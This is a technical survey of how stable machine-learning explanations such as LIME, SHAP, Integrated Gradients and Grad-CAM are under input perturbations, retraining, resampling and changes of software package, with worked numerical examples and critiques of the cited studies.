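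For some decisions, useful advice has to be unstable. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust*, by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven. Recourse means a change that would get the applicant a different decision. Suppose another bank approves anyone whose income score or savings score reaches 1, and an applicant can raise her scores by a total of 0.20. At (0.99, 0.10) she should work on income, and at (0.10, 0.99) on savings, so the advice must switch somewhere between them. If it changed gradually, at some point it would be to divide the effort equally. An applicant at (0.80, 0.80) who followed that advice would reach (0.90, 0.90) and be refused again, although she would have been approved if she had put all her effort into either score.

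## Worst-case changes that random sampling misses

Toolkits estimate Max-Sensitivity by randomly perturbing the input a few times and taking the largest change in the explanation. This estimate can't exceed the true maximum within the perturbation radius, but it may be far lower. A low score therefore means either that the explanation is stable or that the random samples missed a perturbation that changes it substantially.

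### How often random draws miss a flip

The model max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.97). If each feature can change by up to 0.02, lowering the first and raising the second by the full amount gives (0.98, 0.99), where the gradient is (0, 1). The true Max-Sensitivity is therefore 1.41, the distance between the two gradients.

A random copy flips the gradient only if its two changes together close the gap of 0.03. The possible pairs of changes fill a square with sides of 0.04, and the pairs that flip the gradient fill a triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.01, which is 0.00005/0.0016 = 3.1% of the square. With 10 draws, the default in Captum, there is a 73% chance that every draw misses the triangle, and the gradient then gets a perfect score of 0. With 200 draws, the default in Quantus, that chance falls to 0.2%.

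As the number of features grows, drawing more random samples soon stops helping. Suppose the model compares the averages of two equal groups of pixels, which are again 1.00 and 0.97. Lowering every pixel in the first group by 0.02 and raising every pixel in the second by the same amount still flips the gradient, but random changes mostly cancel out within each group, so they are unlikely to flip it.

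| Features in total | Share of random copies that flip the gradient | Chance that 200 copies all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00026% | 99.95% |
| 20 | About 4 in 100 billion | Almost 100% |

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

Papers differ in how they describe the sampled figure. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses the same settings as the example, 10 copies and a radius of 0.02. It calls the result a sampled approximation rather than an exact worst-case bound. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) says the largest change among sampled copies captures "worst-case instability", but the calculation above does not support this.

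### Early evidence from searches

Two studies published in 2019 searched for damaging changes instead of relying on random sampling. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first circulated in 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They let each pixel value change by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and required the predicted class to stay the same. They compared explanations by the rank correlation of all pixels and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring ones.

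Even random changes of this size left an overlap of less than 30% for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Searched changes were far more damaging. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to alter. The contrast was sharper for influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most. On 200 pictures of flowers, random changes reduced the rank correlation between the old and new rankings only to about 0.8. Searched changes left essentially no correlation, and on average only two of the five most influential examples remained in the top five.

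Ghorbani and colleagues give a reason why high dimension matters. For a one-layer model S = g(w·x), a small change δ in the input changes each feature's gradient by the proportion

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If w has length 1 and equal weights on d inputs, the most damaging change of size ε per input makes w·δ equal to ε√d, while changes of the same size with random signs typically give about ε. For the photograph above, √d is 388. This model is too simple to explain the experiments because every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

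Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanations would resemble ones chosen in advance from unrelated images. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images each. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a photograph of a cat. The altered images' explanations closely matched the chosen ones by Pearson correlation, mean squared error and a measure of structural similarity. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

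### SAFARI

Both searches relied on the network's internals, so they can't test methods such as LIME that provide no gradient to follow. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) needs only inputs, predictions and explanations. It looks for small input changes that alter the explanation but keep the predicted class, and for ones that alter the class but keep the explanation, as when a bank cites the same reasons for a refusal and an approval. It compares explanations by Pearson correlation, treating values below 0.4 as inconsistent and values above 0.6 as consistent.

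#### The worst-case measure

For the first kind of failure, the measure is

max D(g(x), g(x′)), over all x′ within r of x that keep the predicted class

Here g is the explanation, and D is the discrepancy between two explanations, usually 1 divided by their correlation. For the second kind, the measure is the smallest discrepancy among changes that alter the class. As printed, the formula for D peaks when the correlation is just above zero and turns negative when the correlation does. This is a flaw, because an explanation with all its scores reversed counts as less discrepant than an unrelated one.

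A genetic algorithm estimates the maximum. It starts with 1,000 random copies of the input and scores each by how far its explanation has moved, with a penalty if the predicted class has changed. It then favours the high-scoring copies, exchanges values between pairs of them, alters some values at random and repeats this for 500 rounds. Huang and colleagues compared this search with random sampling, using 500,000 copies per image for each method. The table shows averages over 100 images.

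| Dataset | Input values | Max-Sensitivity, random | Max-Sensitivity, searched | Lipschitz ratio, random | Lipschitz ratio, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 3,072 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 12,288 | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

Searching for the worst-case change gave a Max-Sensitivity 2.4 times as high as random sampling did on MNIST, 8.5 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as high on CelebA. The gap grows with the number of input values, as the calculation for groups of pixels would suggest, although the networks and radii also differ. The random sampling used 2,500 times as many copies as Quantus does by default. The paper gives the MNIST radius as 0.3 in the text and 0.1 in a table, so anyone repeating those tests will first need to work out which to use.

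The largest change found by a search is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In the max example, the gradient stays at (1, 0) until it flips, so the algorithm would have no direction to follow and would begin as random sampling. Real networks have many small kinks, and their explanations usually start to change earlier.

#### The probabilistic measure

SAFARI's second measure is the share of all permitted changes that cause a failure. Plain sampling can't estimate a very small share, so Huang and colleagues use subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering. It sets an easy threshold that about 10% of the changed copies meet, generates new copies that also meet it, and then sets a harder threshold that about 10% of those meet. If it takes five such steps to reach a failure, the estimated share is 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 100,000.

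Huang and colleagues report that subset simulation needs 15,000 samples for an MNIST failure with a probability of about 5 in a million, while plain sampling needs 11.3 million. The smaller figure appears to leave out the 250 intermediate steps that generate each new sample, each of which requires another explanation. Including them would bring the total to about 3 million, roughly a fourfold reduction from plain sampling. The advantage is still very large for the rarest failures.

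The two measures can lead to very different comparisons of the same methods. On 20 ImageNet photographs, the lowest correlation that the search found was nearly the same for gradient × input (0.159) and Integrated Gradients (0.191). But about 1% of random changes reduced the correlation below 0.4 for gradient × input, compared with about 1 in 10¹⁷ for Integrated Gradients. The lowest correlation is the relevant measure for deliberate manipulation, while the frequency of low correlations is relevant for ordinary noise.

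#### Sources of the instability

LIME did badly on both measures. On MNIST, with 200 samples per explanation, the search reduced the correlation almost to zero, and 69% of random changes made the explanation inconsistent. LIME first divides an image into segments, and small changes to the pixels alter the division. When Huang and colleagues kept the segments fixed, the lowest correlation rose to 0.36 and the share of failures fell to about 1 in 10¹⁵. This suggests that much of LIME's instability came from segmentation, although they conclude that instability comes from the geometry of the model and not from explanation methods.

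Other results do suggest that the model is responsible. Adversarial training raised the lowest correlation on CelebA from 0.08 to 0.55, but reduced the network's accuracy from 91.7% to 78.9%. Kiourti and colleagues object to searched worst cases, arguing that the score reflects the model's own weakness to adversarial changes. Their objection is strong when the aim is to rank explanation methods, but it matters less to a bank that wants to know how much someone could manipulate the explanations of the one model it uses.

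#### Cost

On a data-centre graphics processor, computing 1,000 explanations for CelebA took 0.06 seconds with gradient × input, 693 seconds with SHAP and 740 seconds with LIME. A full search of 500 rounds would take about half a minute per image with gradient × input and more than four days with LIME.

For explanations of text, Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, fix how different the explanation must become and search for the fewest changes to the text that achieve it, so they don't have to choose a radius in advance. An explanation method is more stable if it takes more changes. In the max example, the equivalent minimum change is 0.015 per feature, half the gap between the two inputs.

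### Certified bounds

A search can miss a change that greatly alters the explanation. A certificate guarantees that no change within some radius alters the explanation by more than a stated amount.

For the max model, tracking ranges instead of single values can provide a certificate. With changes of up to 0.01 at (1.00, 0.97), x₁ stays between 0.99 and 1.01 and x₂ between 0.96 and 0.98. These ranges don't overlap, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout. With changes of up to 0.02, the ranges overlap and the certificate fails. Huang and colleagues describe a method by Wicker and colleagues that passes such ranges forwards and backwards through a neural network to certify gradient-based explanations. In large networks, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which can make the limit too loose to be useful.

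*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) derives each explanation from a verified guarantee. For an image of a 7, its method finds pixels that can change by a set amount without turning the prediction into a 9, and presents those pixels as the explanation. This kind of exact verification can be hard to scale to large networks.

#### Limits that depend on smoothness

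Dombrowski and colleagues prove that when the output stays constant along a path, the gradient's direction changes by at most the model's maximum curvature times the path's length. A ReLU network has kinks with unlimited curvature, so the result applies only after replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose sharpness depends on a parameter β. The path can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so even a valid bound may allow large changes between nearby inputs.

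In the max example, a rounded model gives x₁ a gradient of 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))). Moving from (1.00, 0.97) to (0.98, 0.99) lowers this gradient from 0.95 to 0.27 if β is 100, but only from 0.507 to 0.498 if β is 1. Dombrowski and colleagues find that values around 1 work well. The drawback, as with SmoothGrad, is a nearly even split between the features.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proves a similar limit on how far attributions can move for a new version of Integrated Gradients. At each step from the baseline to the input, the method divides the change in output among the features using weights based on their squared gradients. Raising the temperature τ makes these weights more even. Part of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, while the rest reflects the model's own response and doesn't depend on τ.

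At the recommended τ of 3, with a baseline of zero, the method gives attributions of (0.58, 0.42) for the input (1.00, 0.97). Moving the input to (0.98, 0.99) changes the attributions by 0.23, compared with 1.41 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Myana and colleagues report that the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, with about the same faithfulness. Their limit contains two constants for the smoothness of the model and its gradient, which they acknowledge are generally intractable for deep networks. The theorem explains why the method is more stable, but a toolkit couldn't use it to report a number for a particular image.

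#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does supply such a number, by certifying a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, explain 100 noisy copies of an image and mark the top K% of pixels in each as important and the rest as unimportant. If the test establishes that a pixel gets the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies, its majority label stays the same for every change of Euclidean length below

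R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the point below which 75% of a standard normal distribution lies. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. If the votes are too evenly divided, the procedure abstains.

For the max model's gradient at (1.00, 0.97), x₁ is the top feature in only 56% of noisy copies, so the procedure would abstain. At (1.00, 0.70), it is the top feature in 92%, which would usually be enough for a certificate.

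The procedure works with any attribution method and needs only 100 explanations per image, compared with 500,000 for SAFARI's search. But it certifies only the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, not the original scores. The radius is also small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a photograph alters each value by 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, the limit that Ghorbani and colleagues used, gives a length of about 12.

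Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. When they scored the input pixels directly, almost no pixels could be certified for the gradient or Integrated Gradients. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. When they explained the last layer of one network instead, the gradient and guided backpropagation had very high shares, but only because these methods produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. Those maps located the right object no better than chance. The share also counts pixels certified as unimportant, so it may be a poor measure of robustness for the pixels that people look at.

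#### Guarantees about a different property

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify whether the prediction holds when the model receives the features named in an explanation plus a few others. In their example, the features that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a sea turtle, but adding three more changed the prediction to a coral reef. Their method tests whether the explanation is sufficient for the prediction, so an explanation could pass and still change completely after a tiny edit to the input.

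Their statistics apply to any random test, however. If N draws produce no failure, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share of failures is at most ε, provided that

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

If 200 random draws produce no flip, we can be 99% confident that at most 2.3% of permitted changes flip the explanation. With only ten draws, the bound is 37%. Jin and colleagues present the formula behind these bounds as a way to certify "hard stability", which they define as allowing no exceptions, but the formula can't rule out a small share of exceptions. An older method, MuS, does rule them out, but only for a smoothed and less accurate classifier. At the setting used in many of its experiments, its guarantee covers at most two added features.

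*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies the detection of tampered words for models that combine predictions from many random subsets of the input. Its guarantee is about how many of the words an attacker changed will appear among the features reported as important, and it weakens as the attacker changes more words. The default test uses 10,000 subsets, each leaving out 80% of the text, at a 99% confidence level. The model already computes predictions for these subsets, so the explanation and certificate add less than half a second.

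None of these certificates protects users from a model that someone has built so that its explanations mislead.

### Which toolkits test the worst case

Of the toolkits that Le and colleagues surveyed, only Safari, the software that accompanies SAFARI, searches for the worst case. Quantus, Captum and the benchmarks that borrow their metrics use only random sampling, and none of them has a metric that certifies a limit.

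Computing time explains part of the gap. A general-purpose library has to work with LIME and SHAP as well as gradients, and a default setting that takes four days per image would be impractical. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with at most 200 evaluations per input, so a toolkit could offer a worst-case search without using as much computation as SAFARI.

Software design is another obstacle. A search has to reject changes that alter the predicted class, and Captum's sensitivity function can't do this because it doesn't receive the model's predictions. Quantus, by contrast, already receives everything SAFARI's algorithm requires. Huang and colleagues say their measures could be added to existing toolkits, and for Quantus the main barriers seem to be running time and code maintenance.

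Certificates are harder to add to a toolkit than standard metrics. A standard metric scores an explanation method as it is, whereas randomised smoothing replaces the explanation with a smoothed map and certifies that map. Reporting the result as a score for the original method would be misleading, because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed map.

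## Stability across retrained models, explanation methods and software

An explanation can change even when the input stays the same. A bank might refuse the same application twice and give different reasons because it reran the explanation method, retrained its model, switched to another explanation method or installed a different software package.

### Repeated runs of one method

LIME and most versions of SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same input and model can produce different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) counts LIME's explanations as stable if repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results.

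LIME's feature selection magnifies the sampling error. LIME usually keeps only a few features and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that correlates most strongly with the part of the model's output still unexplained. When two features are nearly tied, the choice between them depends on the random copies of the input, and it affects later choices.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest 100 times. The forest, a model that combines many decision trees, was trained to classify breast tumours from 30 features. Each explanation used 1,000 random copies and kept five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

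Their remedy, S-LIME, tests each choice before accepting it. It estimates the chance p that a fresh set of copies would reverse the order of the two leading candidates. If p is above the level α that the user accepts, S-LIME increases the number of copies from n to

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Z_α and Z_p are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and p, respectively. If 1,000 copies leave a 20% chance of reversal and the user accepts 5%, S-LIME needs 1,000 × (1.64/0.84)², or about 3,800 copies. Adding copies cannot separate two features with equal effects, so the user also sets an upper limit on the number of copies.

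The table gives the average overlap between pairs of runs, for 20 runs on one tumour and 20 on one hospital patient. Overlap is the number of features that appear in both runs' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. The hospital model is a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features, which are 25 measurements at each of 24 time steps.

| Features compared | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, patient | S-LIME, patient |
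|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME always found the same top two features for the tumour, but their order sometimes changed. The overlap of 0.61 for the top feature is consistent with one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other ranking first in five.

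S-LIME could use up to 10,000 copies for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient, while LIME used 1,000. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more copies, and S-LIME's own contribution is to work out how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a network of this kind. If so, S-LIME would return the same poor explanation every time.

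#### Sampled SHAP

SHAP replaces the features it leaves out with values usually taken from a random sample of the training data, called the background. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the background average. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 1). A background with averages of (0.5, 0.2) gives scores of (1.0, 0.8), while one with averages of (0.6, 0.1) gives (0.8, 0.9), so the top feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

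In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each test input. Each run used a new background of 100 rows, the size that SHAP's official tutorials commonly use. The table shows their results for a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Test inputs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Inputs whose top feature changed at least once |
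|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

In one case from the German Credit dataset, the network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. This case is extreme, as the same three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs for the median applicant.

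Almost no pair of runs differed in Euclidean distance by more than the reference level that Hwang and colleagues set for random attributions. The rankings still changed because many scores were close together, so a repeat-stability metric based only on distance would not detect these changes.

A larger background dataset reduces disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background rows and 19% with 1,600. However, SHAP also samples combinations of features, which can also cause disagreement. Diabetes has eight features and therefore only 256 combinations, so SHAP can try them all. Disagreement there fell to about zero when Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as the background. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, of which they tried at most 1,024. Even with the whole training set, the top three still differed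 in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks.

Another remedy is to replace the random background with the centres of 100 clusters of training data. This makes the runs agree much more often, but it also changes what SHAP calculates. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons when cluster centres were used, against 6% for the less stable random background.

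#### Repeat stability in toolkits

Of the toolkits that Le and colleagues surveyed, only XAI-Eval tested repeat stability. Computing time is a modest obstacle to adding such a test to the others. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU to explain 9,000 inputs once, or roughly ten seconds per explanation. At that speed, five runs on 300 inputs would take about four hours.

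### Equally accurate models

Model-change stability needs a rule for which models to compare. Researchers often use the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's:

R_ε = {M : loss(M) ≤ loss(M*) + ε}

M* is the best model. Two models in this set can still disagree about a particular applicant, in which case their explanations should differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, therefore compare explanations only when two models predict the same class for the same input. The model-change stability of an explanation method at x is then

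average of s(e_M(x), e_M′(x)), over pairs M, M′ in R_ε with the same predicted class for x

where e_M(x) is the explanation of model M and s is a measure of similarity.

A score can be low even when every explanation is correct. Suppose two columns of the bank's data, x₁ and x₂, always contain the same number. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make identical predictions for every applicant. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each describes its own model exactly. The average cosine similarity over the three pairs is only 0.47. Data on more applicants would not help to choose between the models unless the two columns sometimes differed.

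#### Random seeds

Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in training a neural network: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained 100 networks for each source while holding the other two fixed, and another 100 with all three varying. They used four explanation methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on three tabular and two image datasets.

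Changing the initial weights often produced fewer networks within the accuracy margin, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, their most important features also generally overlapped the least. The three sources of variation differed less on images. The number of similarly accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations vary, and a study that changes only the order of the training data may understate the instability.

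Hwang and colleagues compared retraining the model with rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones, Give Me Some Credit and ACS Income. If two runs of a sampling method on one model already give different top features 43% of the time, a similar rate between two models is little evidence about the effect of retraining. A tester using such a method has to first measure how much the explanations vary between runs on the same model, then average enough runs to make the sampling error small.

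#### Different types of model

Replacing a model with one of another type can change the explanations even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons of SHAP rankings between pairs of models with the same predictions, across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other.

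Some of this disagreement follows from how the models work. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score does not depend on the values of the other features. A tree can learn that experience matters more for people with more education, and each of these features' SHAP scores then depends on the other's value too. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true relationship includes such an interaction, the gap between model types persists however much data there is.

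The evidence is weaker than the claim. Two models count as making "the same predictions" if they give the same yes-or-no labels, even if one gives a refusal a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99. The proof also assumes that two trees with the same labels approach the same underlying function, which is not guaranteed. When Thackshanaramana trained models of one type on the same data, their SHAP rankings had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with no variation, but this would also happen if training produced the same model each time.

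#### Reporting only what the models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) looks for statements that hold across the whole Rashomon set. It examines why a model gives two men, Robert and James, different risk scores. In the best-fitting model, being Black raises Robert's score relative to James's. In some models that fit the data slightly less well, it lowers it. Other statements hold across the whole set, and an analyst could report those with more confidence.

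Consensus across models reflects the data and the prediction task, but an applicant usually wants to know about the model used to refuse her. If her race counts against her in the bank's model, the existence of another accurate model in which it does not is closer to a criticism of the decision than a defence, because the bank could have used that model with little loss of accuracy.

#### Model-change stability in toolkits

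Thackshanaramana notes that Quantus and OpenXAI hold the model fixed while comparing explanation methods. XAI-Eval, with its Consistency metric, was the only exception among the toolkits that Le and colleagues surveyed.

### Whether stability belongs to the model

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that networks can't be ranked by the stability of their explanations until someone specifies the explanation method. On this view, a hospital that wants the most stable explanations from a set of equally accurate networks would have to specify the method before comparing them.

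#### The experiment

Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. All three networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network for the next ten. They compared the explanations after the eighth and nineteenth passes.

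An explanation ought to change when a network corrects a mistake, so the comparison includes only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

They used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives each location in a network's internal grids a weight based on the gradient there, while Grad-CAM++ combines higher-order gradients into one weight for each grid. They scaled every heatmap from 0 to 1 and marked the locations above 0.2. They then calculated the overlap by dividing the area marked both before and after fine-tuning by the area marked in at least one of the two heatmaps. If each heatmap marks 100 locations and they share 82, the overlap is 82/118 = 0.69.

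| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last both times.

#### How strong the reversal is

These averages give rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis accounts for 4.2% of the test images but 52.8% of the weight. InceptionV3's overlap for tuberculosis under LayerCAM is 0.775, against 0.617 for DenseNet201. That difference adds 0.083 to InceptionV3's average, more than its entire lead of 0.078, because the other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet201. InceptionV3's lead therefore depends on at most 141 tuberculosis images.

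Elangovan and Ting also compared the networks image by image, apparently without the class weights. InceptionV3 led by 0.019 under LayerCAM, a difference they call negligible, and DenseNet201 led by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. Within individual classes, the order of these two networks changed between methods only for pneumonia. Under both methods, DenseNet201 led for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 led for tuberculosis and lung opacity.

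The choice of method still affects results greatly for some images. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's barely changes, from 0.825 to 0.818. The method clearly affects how far one network leads another, but there is little evidence that it reverses their ranking.

The measure of similarity has an even larger effect. Elangovan and Ting also report the correlation between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning.

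| Network | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

ResNet50V2 is now the most stable network under both methods, although it was the least stable by overlap. This can happen because overlap depends only on which locations exceed 0.2. For example, if a heatmap of four locations changes from (1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0) to (0.3, 1.0, 0.3, 0), the same three locations exceed 0.2, so the overlap is a perfect 1, but the correlation is only 0.09. By Elangovan and Ting's own reasoning, a claim of stability should name the similarity measure as well as the method.

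Fine-tuning also improved some networks' accuracy more than others'. InceptionV3's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Keeping only correctly classified images does not remove this difference, since InceptionV3 may have come to use better features to classify images it already classified correctly. That change could explain some of its lower stability under Grad-CAM++.

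#### The thesis and the objections to it

Elangovan and Ting compare a claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance, which means little unless the researcher names the test. They argue that a result from one method supports a claim about that method only, and they do not require different methods to agree. They also answer three opposing views.

Elangovan and Ting dispute the view that a single method is enough if it suits the network and the task. They argue that nobody has established how to match methods to networks, and that Grad-CAM is common in medical imaging largely by convention. This is a reason to doubt general claims of stability based on one method, but it matters less to a hospital that will only ever show its doctors LayerCAM heatmaps, because the hospital needs to know how those heatmaps behave.

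Others accept unstable explanations as long as the predictions stay accurate. Elangovan and Ting respond that doctors lose trust when the highlighted region moves but the diagnosis stays the same. They also interpret the movement as a reorganisation inside the network. If they are right about the reorganisation, the new heatmap may accurately reflect a real change, and an unchanged heatmap would have hidden it.

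The last view is that methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is expected and informative. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and take it as a reason to use several methods. But it is hard to reconcile with their advice to prefer DenseNet201 because its overlap differs by only 1.3% between methods, and with their proposal that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability varies between methods. If two methods measure different things, there is no obvious reason to want equal scores from them. Equal scores also do not imply that the two methods produce similar heatmaps, since each score only compares heatmaps from the same method.

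The experiment covers two closely related methods, three networks of one general kind and one medical task. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201's many connections between layers make it less dependent on the explanation method. Testing this would require training each network several times and including a method from outside the Grad-CAM family. Their advice to regulators depends less on the experiment's details. They recommend that makers of medical devices name the explanation method when they apply for approval and validate the device's explanations again if they change the method.

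### Disagreement between methods

Two explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction from the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in a paper first circulated in 2022. Elangovan and Ting report that 84% of the practitioners in that study had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that most had no principled way to resolve them. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients often contradicted one another on four real datasets. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such studies had covered only one or a few models, so it remained unclear whether the same pairs of methods disagree on every model.

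Disagreement between explanation methods is a fault only if they are meant to calculate the same thing. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and SHAP should match exactly when the Integrated Gradients baseline equals the SHAP background average. For example, with the model 2x₁ + x₂, the input (1, 1) and the averages (0.5, 0.2), both give (1.0, 0.8). Any difference would indicate a sampling error or a software fault.

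Even two versions of SHAP can have different aims. Suppose a model uses only x₁, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and the applicant has a value of 1 for each. Marginal SHAP, the usual version, replaces a missing x₁ with values from the background data regardless of x₂, and gives scores of (1, 0). Conditional SHAP draws the missing value only from people with the same x₂, which reveals x₁, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). Marginal scores show which features the model uses directly, while conditional scores show which features carry the information it uses.

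An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a postcode needs the marginal version, while one who suspects that another feature is a proxy for race may learn more from the conditional version. Their average, (0.75, 0.25), doesn't help with either question. For the same reason, a majority vote among several methods is weak evidence, particularly if most define importance the same way.

Toolkits test agreement between explanation methods. Le and colleagues list OpenXAI's six agreement measures, Shapash's Consistency metric, and XAI-Eval's measure of structural similarity between heatmaps. A high score indicates that a second method would give a similar explanation, but not whether the two methods should agree.

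### Two versions of Integrated Gradients

Two packages that implement the same method should produce the same explanations when given the same settings, but in August 2026 Peter and colleagues reported a case in which they did not. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from 12-channel recordings, and it classified 97% of the test recordings correctly. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients in TSInterpret, which uses Captum's code, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which uses code from the Zennit library. Both used a baseline of zero and 50 steps along the path from the baseline to the input.

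Over 443 recordings, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5, so one version's ranking of a whole recording was almost useless for predicting the other's. The highest-scoring 5% of points had an average overlap of 0.26, meaning about 41% of each version's top points also appeared in the other's. Two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the versions partly agreed on the highest-scoring points and disagreed about the rest.

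In the recording shown by Peter and colleagues, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors associate with the condition. This makes the Zennit version look more convincing but does not show that its calculation is correct, because the network might have relied on something else.

Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the packages explained different outputs, such as the final probability and the raw class score. A mismatch of this kind caused the DeepLIFT fault that Lee and colleagues found in Captum with XAI-Units. Checking the total of the Integrated Gradients scores could narrow the search, because it should equal the difference between the model's outputs for the recording and the baseline. If the probability is 0.97 for the recording and 0.02 for the baseline, the scores should add up to about 0.95. A version with a different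 total is either wrong or explaining a different output. Passing the check would not prove a version correct, since the scores can have the right total but be assigned to the wrong points.

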